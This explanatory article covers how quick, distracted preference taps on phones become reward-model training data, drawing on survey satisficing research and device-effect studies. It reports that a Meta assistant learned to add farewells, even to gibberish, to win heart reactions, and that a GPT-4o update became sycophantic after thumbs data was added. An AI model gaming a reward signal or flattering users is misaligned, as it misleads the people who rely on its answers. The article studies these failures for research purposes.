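# How hurried and distracted ratings on phones affect the preference data that trains reward models

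## How a quick choice on a phone becomes training data

Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on human opinion. People look at answers an assistant has written and mark the ones they prefer, and the company uses those marks to steer the assistant toward similar answers. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some raters judge answers for a living, while others are ordinary users, often on a phone, who judge an answer because a question appeared while they were looking something up.

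Suppose a person on a bus asks ChatGPT whether two common painkillers are safe together. ChatGPT shows two answers and the message "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." (*Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, quotes this wording.) Both answers are too long to fit on the screen, and the person's stop is coming up. The person taps the first answer and puts the phone away.

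Tapping one of two AI answers on a phone creates a preference label, which records that the person judged that answer better. (A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is also a preference label.) The record of a comparison includes the question, both answers and the person's choice, but it wouldn't show that the person had read only two lines of one answer and none of the other.

### From the tap to the assistant

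During training, an assistant generates far more answers than any company could show to human judges. So the company trains a second model, called the reward model, on preference labels to score answers in the judges' place, and uses those scores to train the assistant. OpenAI built the first ChatGPT this way. It took conversations that its trainers had held with the chatbot, generated several alternative replies at some point in each, and had the trainers rank them. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to guide the final training.

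Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons for starting from comparisons. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. Lambert also cautions that the winner of a comparison is only better than the other answer on the screen and that both may be wrong, which matters for the painkiller question.

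To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and σ turns any gap between them into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, since the gap stays the same.

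Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the labels. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta trains its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give the standard one:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 73%. If the person on the bus taps A, the loss is −log(0.73), about 0.31. If they tap B, it is −log(0.27), about 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which widens the gap if they tapped A and narrows it if they tapped B. The strength of the adjustment equals the probability the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.27 if they tap A and 0.73 if they tap B. In this example, a label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore has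 nearly three times the effect of one that agrees with it. That is sensible when a careful reader has spotted an error, but the adjustment is just as large when someone's thumb landed on the nearest button.

Training on labels for single answers works slightly differently, because there is no losing answer's score to subtract. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on heart reactions in its Meta AI chatbot. The model estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. Its training set held a million replies, each with up to ten turns of preceding conversation, and each marked 1 if a user had left a heart and 0 if not. A zero might mean that the user disliked the reply, but it might equally mean that the user never finished reading it or doesn't leave hearts on anything.

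Either way, in the last step the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Companies usually combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the signals the company uses, and it attributes the assistant's eventual behaviour to which signals are chosen and how much weight each gets.

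Meta's heart experiment shows unusually clearly how taps from users can change an assistant's behavior. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to the heart score: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then released them to randomly chosen users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. People tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had earned hearts at twice the average rate. The reward model learned this pattern and passed it on to the assistant. In the version with the highest weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some users got a farewell in reply to gibberish.

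### Who supplies the labels

The person on the bus saw an in-app comparison, a request to choose between two answers that appears during an ordinary user's conversation. Companies also collect labels from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and similar reactions, from public voting sites, and from paid raters. People's reasons to pay attention differ considerably across these channels.

Users choose whether to press the thumbs buttons, and they get little in return. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs at some point, with daily users more likely to have done so. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The study sought out people who had given feedback, so the 76% doesn't apply to users in general. It is also the share of people who had ever rated an answer,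 not the share of answers that were rated. In Meta AI, only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

Many of these ratings probably come from phones, at least at Meta. Meta AI users leave a heart by pressing and holding a message, a touchscreen gesture, and Meta's chat characters are in apps that people mostly associate with phones. None of the companies reports ratings by device.

OpenAI and Meta have disclosed some of how they use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback on false answers, along with additional comparison data, to train reward models for GPT-4. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that used thumbs data as an extra source of reward, but withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. On its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI warns users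 who have opted out of training that if they rate a reply, the company may still train on the whole conversation. Meta has been more cautious with its characters. Nie and colleagues found models of thumbs behaviour unsuitable as a direct reward, and used them only as one of several scores for choosing good replies to imitate.

In-app comparisons reach people who never volunteered to rate responses. The benefit of choosing well, according to OpenAI's on-screen text, is a better ChatGPT at some later date. The immediate benefit is getting the question out of the way, which any answer achieves. Users are quite likely to see these comparisons on a phone, as with ChatGPT generally, though OpenAI publishes no figure.

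It is less clear whether these choices are used for training. Lambert says that, depending on the application, some companies train on them directly and others use them only to see which of two models people prefer. OpenAI describes the second use, listing side-by-side preferences among the measures it checks when it tries a new model on a small group of users. It does not say whether the choices also reach a reward model, but even choices used only to compare models help decide which model everyone gets.

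Google is more explicit about AI Studio, a smaller product for software developers. According to its *Feedback* policy, users occasionally see two responses side by side, and Google may use their votes to develop its machine learning technologies. Google records the prompt, both responses, the vote, the model and its settings, and "system metadata". The policy does not list the device or how long the person took to decide. Most AI Studio users are presumably at a computer anyway.

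Public voting sites work the same way, except that people go there on purpose. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a question, gets answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site mainly serves to rank models. Visitors may come for the answers or to compare the models, and those who come to compare have at least some reason to read both answers. Lambert gives no figures on who votes or on what device, so calling these votes careful would be a guess.

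Paid raters usually get instructions. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, and writes a summary of what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human reviewers too. Rating tasks like OpenAI's are awkward on a phone, so most of this work probably happens on computers. To write the summary, contractors also have to do some reading, at least of the prompt. Pay alone doesn't ensure that raters read, and some contractors have admitted to not reading what they rate.

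Public evidence suggests that paid raters still influence reward models more than people tapping on their phones do. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. In the heart experiment, the reward models built on annotators' judgments kept their full weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the heart score got 0.3 at most. Nie and colleagues also relied mainly on trained annotators, because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Hurried taps are therefore probably a small part of what trains most assistants, but even a small part can matter. By OpenAI's own account, the new thumbs signal and other changes in the GPT-4o update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

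### Phones bring different questions

People ask different things on phones and computers, so comparing phone ratings with computer ratings in a feedback log doesn't isolate the effect of the phone.

Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant from January to September 2025. They sampled about 144,000 conversations a day at random, excluded anyone signed in through an employer or a school, and used software to sort each conversation by topic. On phones, health and fitness was the most common topic at every hour of the day and in every month. On computers, "Work and Career" overtook "Technology" as the most common topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. When the researchers paired each topic with what the user was trying to do, no work topic made the monthly top ten on phones. These rankings don't show how far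 health led on phones, but the pattern held for nine months, so it is unlikely to be noise.

As a result, any log of feedback mixes the effect of the device with the effect of the subject matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that on every device 60% of ratings on health answers are thumbs-up, compared with 80% on all other answers, and that everyone reads with equal care. If health makes up 70% of the ratings on phones and 20% of those on computers, then phones will show 66% thumbs-up and computers 76%. An analyst could easily attribute the ten-point gap to distracted phone users, even though it comes entirely from the difference in subject matter.

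Ratings can depend on the kind of request, as this example assumes. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. It differed so much that their models could predict reactions by recognising the type of request, without judging the reply.

Conversations on phones are more often about health, so if people on phones do judge answers less carefully, their careless labels will fall disproportionately on questions where a confident wrong answer can hurt someone. This is an inference from what people ask, since Costa-Gomes and colleagues counted conversations, not ratings.

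Isolating a device effect (a difference caused by the device itself rather than by who uses it or for what) would take an experiment. A company could randomly assign people to phones or computers, show both groups the same pairs of answers, and compare their choices. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI preference labels. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, where researchers have studied device effects for much longer.

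### The people who click are a selected group

Even on a single device and a single topic, people who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down differ from those who don't. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of which jobs AI can help with, used two sets of about 100,000 Copilot conversations from 2024. One was a random sample, and the other contained only conversations in which the user had clicked a thumb. The researchers did most of their analysis on the random sample, citing the "potential for strong selection bias" in which users give this feedback and for which tasks.

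That is a warning, not a measurement, and their results are also somewhat reassuring. They had a language model judge whether Copilot had completed each user's task. Across different kinds of work activity, the completion rate and the share of positive thumbs had a correlation above 0.75. So thumbs ratings seem decent at showing which activities go better than others, but they could still give a very wrong idea of how well things go overall.

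Two Cisco researchers, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that ratings often misrepresent how satisfied users are. People click mostly when they are delighted or, more often, annoyed, and the many who are merely content don't click. In one deployed system the paper cites, 34% of the ratings were positive, but its correction method estimated that 83% of the answers were satisfactory. If a single difference in click rates explained the whole gap, dissatisfied users would have to click about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones, which is a large difference but not an absurd one for a complaint button. However, nobody checked the 83% estimate against a full set of human judgments, and the paper's own tests used simulated feedback.

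In-app comparisons partly correct this selection effect, because the app decides when to ask for a rating instead of waiting for the user to offer one. But a user who taps thumbs up or down already has an opinion, while the person on the bus had none when the app asked. If the app lets people skip the question, some of the selection returns, since those in the greatest hurry will presumably skip it most.

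### How short phone sessions are

The hurry in the bus example, at least, is typical of phone use, much of which comes in micro-sessions lasting from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. *Mobile Phone Use as Sequential Processes* (2019) reports an average of 47 logged sessions per person per day, with a median length of 74 seconds. *Beyond Self-Report*, an earlier logging study, found that 55% of uses lasted less than 30 seconds and that people picked up their phones about 85 times a day. The results probably differ in part because the studies define a session differently, since counting every glance at the clock yields more sessions and shorter ones. Among the college students in *Unlocking Mental Health* (2025), a typical unlock led to between two and four minutes of use.

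Many in-app comparisons must reach people whose sessions last much longer than the 74-second median in the 2019 data. The mean session was 262 seconds because a minority of sessions ran very long, and long sessions contain more moments at which a comparison could appear. Given that mean and a standard deviation of 562 seconds, a moment picked at random from all phone use would fall, on average, in a session of about 24 minutes. The figures also cover every kind of app, and a chat with an assistant probably takes longer than checking a notification.

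More importantly, these logs show phone use, not distraction. They can record when the screen turned on and off and which app was open, but not whether the person was watching for their stop or had the television on. Session length isn't a reliable guide to attention either, since someone can concentrate fully for twenty seconds or barely pay attention for forty minutes. The tap on the bus would leave the same record as a tap from someone at a quiet kitchen table who had read both answers before choosing.

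## Why people give answers that are merely good enough

Survey researchers had this problem before chat assistants existed, since a ticked box doesn't show how much thought went into it either. They usually explain careless answers as satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on, without doing the work an accurate answer needs. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s, and Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied it to surveys in *Satisficing*. Most later work relies on the version in Krosnick's (1991) *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*.

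### What people skip, and when

Krosnick assumes that answering a question properly takes four steps. A person works out what the question means, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and picks one of the available responses to report that judgment. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) had described a similar sequence in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*.

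For the person on the bus, understanding the question means deciding whether "prefer" refers to the more accurate answer or the friendlier one. Someone answering a survey question about taxes has to search their memory, but someone comparing two answers about painkillers has most of the material on the screen, so the equivalent of recall is mostly reading. Judgment means weighing what the two answers say. Reporting means tapping an answer, which is the only step the app requires.

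People can cut corners on these steps in two ways. In weak satisficing, they go through all four but do some carelessly, for instance by skimming both answers and going with a first impression. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgment and go more or less straight from the question to a response. In an AI comparison, either shortcut produces a low-attention judgment, meaning a preference label from someone who didn't properly read or weigh both answers.

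Krosnick thought that people satisfice more when the task is hard, when they are less able to do it, and when they have little motivation. He combined the three like this:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / (a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation))

The a's are weights. The ratio can go above 1, so it's best to treat it as a claim about how the three causes combine, not as a true probability. Because the causes are multiplied, making a task harder raises the ratio much more when people don't care about it. Suppose, in invented units with all the weights set to 1, that ability and motivation are both 4. Raising the difficulty from 2 to 4 then raises the ratio from 0.125 to 0.25. If motivation is only 1, the same change raises it from 0.5 to 1, which is four times as large an increase.

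Struminskaya, Weyandt and Bosnjak (2015) note in *The Effects of Questionnaire Completion Using Mobile Devices on Data Quality* that a small screen, a touchscreen and being away from home can all make answering harder. A phone user interrupted by an in-app comparison also has little reason to try. If Krosnick is right that difficulty and low motivation multiply each other's effects, a small screen should spoil more of these users' labels than it would for equally able people with a strong reason to choose well.

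There is decent evidence that task difficulty, motivation and ability each affect answers, but thinner evidence that their effects multiply. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 141 journal articles published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty had a significant effect in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64, though not always in the direction the theory predicts. Of the 64 articles that looked at more than one cause, and so could have tested how they combine, only half reported a significant interaction. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so even these figures may overstate the support for the theory.

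### The forms it takes

Satisficing can take several forms, and some have much better support than others. For each form, Roberts and colleagues counted how many articles found it increasing under the conditions that Krosnick's theory names, and how many found the opposite. They didn't count null results separately for each form.

| Form in surveys | Articles examining it | Effect as predicted | Opposite effect |
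|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option because of its place in the list | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Agreeing with statements | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Giving the same answer down a list | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Choosing the midpoint | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |

These forms apply to AI comparisons mostly by analogy, because the tasks differ. A person comparing AI replies may have to read two 400-word texts before answering, whereas a survey respondent may have to work through forty questions about crime policy.

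**Taking the first acceptable option** is a weak form of satisficing. A survey respondent reads down a list, reaches something reasonable and stops. The likely equivalent in rating AI answers is to read the first answer, find nothing wrong with it and tap it without properly reading the second. The harm depends on how the app orders the answers. If it shuffles them, these taps land on better and worse answers about equally often, which adds random error. If one model's answers always come first, the habit makes that model look better than it is. The survey behaviour is well supported, but extending it to AI answers is a conjecture.

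**Agreeing with statements** is also a weak form. Some people say yes to whatever a question asserts because finding reasons to say no takes more effort. Suppose the person on the bus had asked, "These two are fine together, right?" They might choose an answer beginning "Yes" over one beginning "It depends on your kidneys" because it takes less effort to accept. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which used thumbs ratings as an extra reward, fits this idea but doesn't test it, since people who read every word may like flattery too. The survey evidence isn't strong either, with eight articles supporting the idea and six opposing it. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people and cultures differ in how readily they agree, for reasons unrelated to effort.

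**Giving the same answer down a list** is a strong form of settling for a good-enough answer. For example, someone rating ten politicians from 1 to 5 gives them all a 3. A paid rater who has to score a reply separately for accuracy, tone and helpfulness could do the same, or press the left-hand button through a whole batch of comparisons. A phone user who sees a single comparison has no list to go down, so this conjecture applies mainly to paid work. Even in surveys, the results are close to evenly split.

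**Choosing the midpoint or "don't know"** lets people finish without taking a side. Krosnick counted "don't know" as strong satisficing, and later researchers added the midpoint as an indicator. When raters compare two answers, the counterpart is to declare a tie, as Arena allows, or to skip the question if the app permits it. This is also an analogy, and a tie would be hard to interpret because two answers can be equally good.

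**Answering at random** is what Krosnick called mental coin-flipping. In a comparison, it would mean tapping either answer for no reason, which produces purely random error. Only two of the 141 articles studied it, probably because a random answer looks just like a considered one until someone asks the question again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found some direct evidence of inconsistent answering in two datasets of AI ratings, but the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, which purely random answering would not do.

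### Having no preference to report

An answer is satisficing only if more care would have produced a better one, and sometimes neither option is better. Suppose ChatGPT asks someone to choose between "Hello! How can I help you today?" and "Hi there! What can I do for you?" They can read both in three seconds and still have no preference after thinking for longer. If the app requires a choice, it will record theirs as a preference label like any other.

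Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea famous in 1964. He found that on several political issues, people's answers barely predicted how they would answer the same question later, and he concluded that many of them had no stable opinion. They answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

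Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to AI feedback and use greetings as an example of content that gives people no basis for a preference. They don't think all AI ratings are like this. Comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract survey question, and most people probably do prefer an answer that is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues worry more about contested matters, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or harmful.

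Inattention and non-attitudes need different remedies. More time or a bigger screen might help an inattentive person find out which answer they prefer. Neither would give anyone a real preference between two greetings, so it makes sense to let people say they don't mind, or not to ask. The painkiller question raises a different problem, which in Krosnick's terms is a lack of ability. The person on the bus surely cares which answer is right, but may be unable to tell even after reading both.

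Researchers disagree about how common non-attitudes are. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) ran experiments in which people answered the same two-option question twice within one survey, usually with several similar questions in between. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two options described by a list of features, which is closer to comparing two AI answers than an ordinary opinion question is. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. People seem to normally forget the first question. In an earlier study with the same setup, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question.

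If everyone had tossed a coin both times, 50% would have changed their answers. The observed 23% has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps 46% of respondents have no preference and toss a coin, so that half of them switch, while the other 54% always give the same answer. Or perhaps everyone has a usual answer but gives the other one about 13% of the time, so that 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or again about 23%, switch. Converse's view is closer to the first explanation. Jenke and King prefer something like the second, and argue that human choice is inherently quite random, even when people have real preferences.

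One of their reasons is that people's political views are notoriously hard to change, which would be odd if most people had none. They also tested whether poor question wording made answers unstable, by comparing older wordings with improved ones in four experiments. Improved wording made answers slightly less stable for two questions and slightly more stable for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

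The argument that survey answers reflect real opinions rather than non-attitudes is persuasive for major political issues. It is much weaker for ratings of AI answers, because most people have spent years forming a view on abortion but have no existing view on a reply such as "Hi there!"

The effect on the reward model depends on which explanation is right. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some inconsistency in people's choices because it predicts a probability rather than a fixed choice. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who would choose answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they add that such models can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from choices that vary with wording or the order of presentation.

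In a middle case, people have relevant opinions but assemble an answer on the spot. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer political questions from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. On this view, the person on the bus might choose the more cautious painkiller answer just after reading about an overdose, and the friendlier one on another day. Both choices would be sincere, but they wouldn't help much in predicting what the person would want next week.

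### Why a longer answer can win without being read

A person who has to choose but doesn't want to read can rely on surface cues, which are features visible without careful reading, such as an answer's length, formatting, position or confident tone. The resulting mistakes are cue-driven errors. They aren't random, and if many hurried people use the same cue, their mistakes lean the same way.

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain that people who notice over the years that strong cases tend to come with longer and more detailed arguments may learn to treat length as a sign of strength. They can then apply this rule without checking whether any of the arguments are good.

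In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave people persuasive messages containing either three or nine arguments. They varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, and how much the readers had at stake in the issue. Readers with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three. Those with more at stake paid attention to what the extra arguments said, so the effect of adding arguments depended on how good they were.

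Petty and Cacioppo's result may not apply directly to a phone user choosing between a three-point answer and a nine-point one, although researchers have measured a preference for longer answers in AI ratings. Petty and Cacioppo measured how far people agreed with a message, and nobody had to choose between two messages. Low involvement is also not quite the same as being in a hurry, since the person on the bus may care a lot about painkillers and still have only ten seconds.

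Results from similar experiments are also mixed. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 study, again compared nine arguments with three, and made some students highly involved by letting them vote on their own exam questions. It found no significant main effect of either factor. The study did not successfully replicate the earlier result, but it doesn't flatly contradict it, because a main effect averages over everyone and could hide the effect of a cue that moves only uninvolved readers.

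In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave readers either two arguments or six, from a speaker who was either likable or not. Readers who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, regardless of the speaker's likability. Those who expected to discuss something else were swayed by the speaker's likability and not by the number of arguments. In a related experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that argument quality mattered most to readers with a personal stake, while the source's expertise mattered most to the others.

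One way to reconcile these results is that uninvolved people use whatever cue is easiest, and a likable speaker is an easier cue than the number of arguments. If so, the features that hurried raters reward depend on which cues are available. When both answers come from the same assistant, raters have no speaker to like or dislike, so length and formatting might influence them more. This is a guess, but experiments on AI ratings could test it.

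Even the careful readers in these experiments weren't necessarily good judges of truth. *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments (2002)* notes that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts when people think about it. O'Keefe, whom the paper cites, objected that this definition protects the theory from failure. If strong arguments didn't persuade careful readers, researchers could conclude that the arguments hadn't been strong. The definition also limits what the experiments can show about AI answers. A false answer about painkillers that is fluent and well organised could easily produce favourable thoughts in a layperson who reads every word.

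Psychologists also disagree about whether following cues is a separate kind of thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that it isn't. In their view, length is evidence like any other, though quick to use and not very reliable. Length does seem to be useful evidence in much of ordinary life, where a detailed reply from a pharmacist probably suggests more care than a one-word reply. It is less useful for judging an assistant that can easily produce another five paragraphs.

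### Doubts about satisficing theory

Satisficing may be too appealing an explanation. Roberts and colleagues found that researchers who don't see the careless answers they expected usually conclude that people weren't satisficing in that survey, instead of questioning the theory. Very few studies measure satisficing directly. Researchers usually observe a pattern, such as identical answers down a list, and assume that low effort caused it. But someone who gives ten politicians the same score might be lazy or might have an equally low opinion of all ten.

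The forms also don't seem to have a single cause. If low effort caused all of them, the same conditions should make all of them more common. Position effects and "don't know" answers follow the theory fairly well, but findings on agreement and identical answers contradict it nearly as often as they support it. Some of this difference may arise because researchers measure the forms in different ways. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a set of AI ratings with one sign of carelessness must have the others too.

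Motivation is also less straightforward than the formula suggests. Using a 1980 American survey, Krosnick and Alwin found more satisficing among people with less cognitive sophistication, but not among people who considered the topic unimportant. Later studies often did find effects of motivation, so this result doesn't settle the question, but it makes it harder to assume that people will rate health answers carefully just because health matters to them.

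Krosnick wrote as if people decide to lower their standards once the effort stops being worthwhile. Roberts and colleagues note that research on judgment suggests people often take shortcuts automatically. If someone rating answers on a bus doesn't notice taking a shortcut, a message asking them to try harder may not help much.

If raters did decide to hurry, it is hard to fault them. Reading both answers might have made them miss their bus or train stop, for very little in return, and most people would make the same choice. A quick choice can be accurate when one answer is in the wrong language or doesn't address the question. It is much less likely to be accurate when both answers are fluent and differ only in the maximum dose they give for a drug.

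## What phones and distraction do to survey answers

When people began opening online surveys on their phones, survey researchers worried about small screens and noisy surroundings, and they have compared phones with computers ever since. People on phones abandon surveys more often and type shorter answers, but those who finish seem to choose between ready-made options about as carefully as people on computers do. These findings are fairly reassuring for surveys but less so for AI ratings, mainly because survey questions are short and the people who finish surveys have set aside some time for them.

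### Separating the phone from the person holding it

The simplest kind of study lets people answer on any device, so its results reflect differences between people who choose phones and people who choose computers, as well as any effect of the device itself.

In *Device effects on survey response quality*, Clement, Severin-Nielsen and Shamshiri-Petersen (2020) analysed two surveys of randomly sampled Danish adults, one about religion in 2018 with 1,865 respondents and one about inequality in 2019 with 1,139. In the 2018 survey, phone users' odds of being among the fastest quarter to finish were 1.5 times those of computer users. But phone users also tended to be younger and were more often women, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, so this result doesn't show that phones make people rush.

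In *Comparing Data Quality and Response Behavior Between Smartphone, Tablet, and Computer Devices*, Décieux and Sischka (2024) used a more elaborate correction, propensity weighting. Of the several thousand emigrants from Germany they surveyed, about 70% answered on a computer, 22% on a phone and 8% on a tablet. They used each person's age, gender, education and household to estimate how likely that person was to use each device. They then gave more weight to people whose device was unlikely for someone like them.

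Suppose 100 people over 50 respond, 20 on phones and 80 on computers. Each phone user gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each computer user gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Each group then counts as 100 people. If the researchers weight every age group this way, phone users and computer users end up with the same mix of ages, so age can no longer explain a difference in their answers.

This correction only works for characteristics that researchers have measured. Neither the Danish nor the German team adjusted for how busy people were when they answered. If busy people tend to answer on their phones, the effects of their haste would look like effects of the device.

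Assigning devices at random should even out such differences, but people can refuse to take part. Mavletova (2013), in *Data Quality in PC and Mobile Web Surveys*, randomly assigned members of a Russian online panel to answer on a phone or a computer in late 2011. When she asked whether they would take part, 98.6% of the computer group agreed but only 44.9% of the phone group did. Among those she then invited to the main survey, 81.9% of the computer group and 40.1% of the phone group completed it on their assigned device. Those who finished on phones were younger and used the mobile internet more than those who finished on computers, so some self-selection remained.

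In a crossover experiment, each person answers on both devices, so researchers can compare the same person's answers across devices. Antoun, Couper and Conrad (2017), in *Effects of Mobile versus PC Web on Survey Response Quality*, invited 1,390 members of a Dutch panel to fill in a questionnaire once on a phone and once on a computer. Revilla, Toninelli and Ochoa (2016), in *PCs versus Smartphones in answering web surveys*, ran a similar experiment in Spain with 1,800 people, 1,608 of whom came back for the second round. On phones, some people saw a layout adapted to the small screen, while others saw one designed for computers and usually had to zoom and scroll sideways. A third of the participants got the same version both times, which helps separate the effect of switching from the effect of answering again.

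Clement and colleagues object that experiments force some people to use a device they wouldn't have chosen, which could make their answers worse and exaggerate the harm phones do. Metzler (2018) studied people answering on the device they prefer, and the results for data quality were inconclusive. If the objection is right, experiments that still find little difference are stronger evidence that phones do little harm.

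### More people give up on a phone

The most consistent finding is that people on phones are more likely to quit a survey partway through. Clement and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies in which the average quit rate was about 13% on mobile devices and 5% on computers. Better layouts haven't closed the gap. Décieux and Sischka's questionnaire adapted to the screen, yet phone users who were still answering at any given point were about 2.1 times as likely to quit as computer users. Tablet users were not significantly more likely to quit than computer users.

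Phone users dropped out particularly at an eight-part question about why they had moved abroad, which the phone layout had split into separate items, and at a set of questions about their household. Many of them seem to tolerate a survey until it becomes laborious.

Wenz (2017), in *Completing Web Surveys on Mobile Devices*, examined screen size in an English survey that showed phone users the ordinary computer page. On phones with screens under four inches, 31.8% of people quit, compared with 15.4% on larger phones, 7.8% on small tablets and 4.3% on large tablets. This pattern suggests that people quit more often on smaller screens, but the 31.8% is only 7 of 22 people, and few people still use phones that small. Quitting was also the only measure on which people with larger phones differed significantly from people with large tablets.

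Mavletova found a wider gap, with 18.3% quitting on phones and 1.5% on computers, but her data are from 2011. A fifth of her phone respondents didn't have smartphones. Mobile connections were also slow, which was the main reason her short questionnaire took about 15 minutes on a phone and 5 on a computer.

People on phones also type less. When Mavletova asked respondents what "healthy food" meant to them, computer users wrote 85 characters on average and phone users 55. In Décieux and Sischka's weighted results, typed answers were about 38% shorter on phones. Soszynski (2025), in *Smartphone or Laptop?*, surveyed customers of energy-saving programmes in the American Pacific Northwest. Households wrote an average of 153 characters on computers and 119 on phones, but the difference among business customers was not significant.

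Shorter answers don't necessarily mean less effort. Mavletova's phone users wrote less than computer users on the healthy-food question but spent longer on it (125 seconds compared with 88), presumably because typing on a phone was slow. This matters for written feedback, such as the critiques that OpenAI's contractors write, but has little bearing on an in-app comparison, which takes one tap.

### Careless choices look much the same

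Several of these studies also looked for the forms of satisficing that Krosnick's theory predicts. Some included attention checks, which are planted items with a known correct response, such as an instruction to leave a question blank.

In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025) gave the same tasks to paid survey-takers on several recruitment platforms, with 2,096 respondents in 2021 and 1,635 in 2024. Work on these platforms is the closest thing in the survey literature to paid AI rating. *Device Effects and Response Quality in Online Surveys*, a preprint, compares phones and computers in the Czech part of an international survey of family life.

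| Sign of carelessness | Little or no difference by device | Difference by device |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with statements | Clement and colleagues, 2019 survey | Clement and colleagues, 2018 survey: more on phones |
| Giving the same answer down a list | Clement and colleagues; Soszynski | *Device Effects and Response Quality in Online Surveys*: more on phones; Décieux and Sischka: less on phones |
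| Choosing the first option | Clement and colleagues; Mavletova, most questions | Mavletova, one question: more on computers |
| Saying "don't know" | Mavletova; Soszynski | Décieux and Sischka: more on phones, though rare on both |
| Failing attention checks | Esch and colleagues, most platforms; Revilla and colleagues, adapted layout | Revilla and colleagues, unadapted layout: more on phones |

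The exceptions go in different directions, and some disappeared when the survey was repeated. Danish phone users strongly agreed with more statements than computer users in 2018 but not in 2019. Clement and colleagues could have missed small differences because they recorded only whether each person was among the most careless quarter on a given measure, but other studies with finer measures also found little. Clement and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Tourangeau and others, who randomly assigned people to phones, tablets or laptops. They concluded that the phone data were just as good by most standards, even though the questionnaire wasn't adapted to phones.

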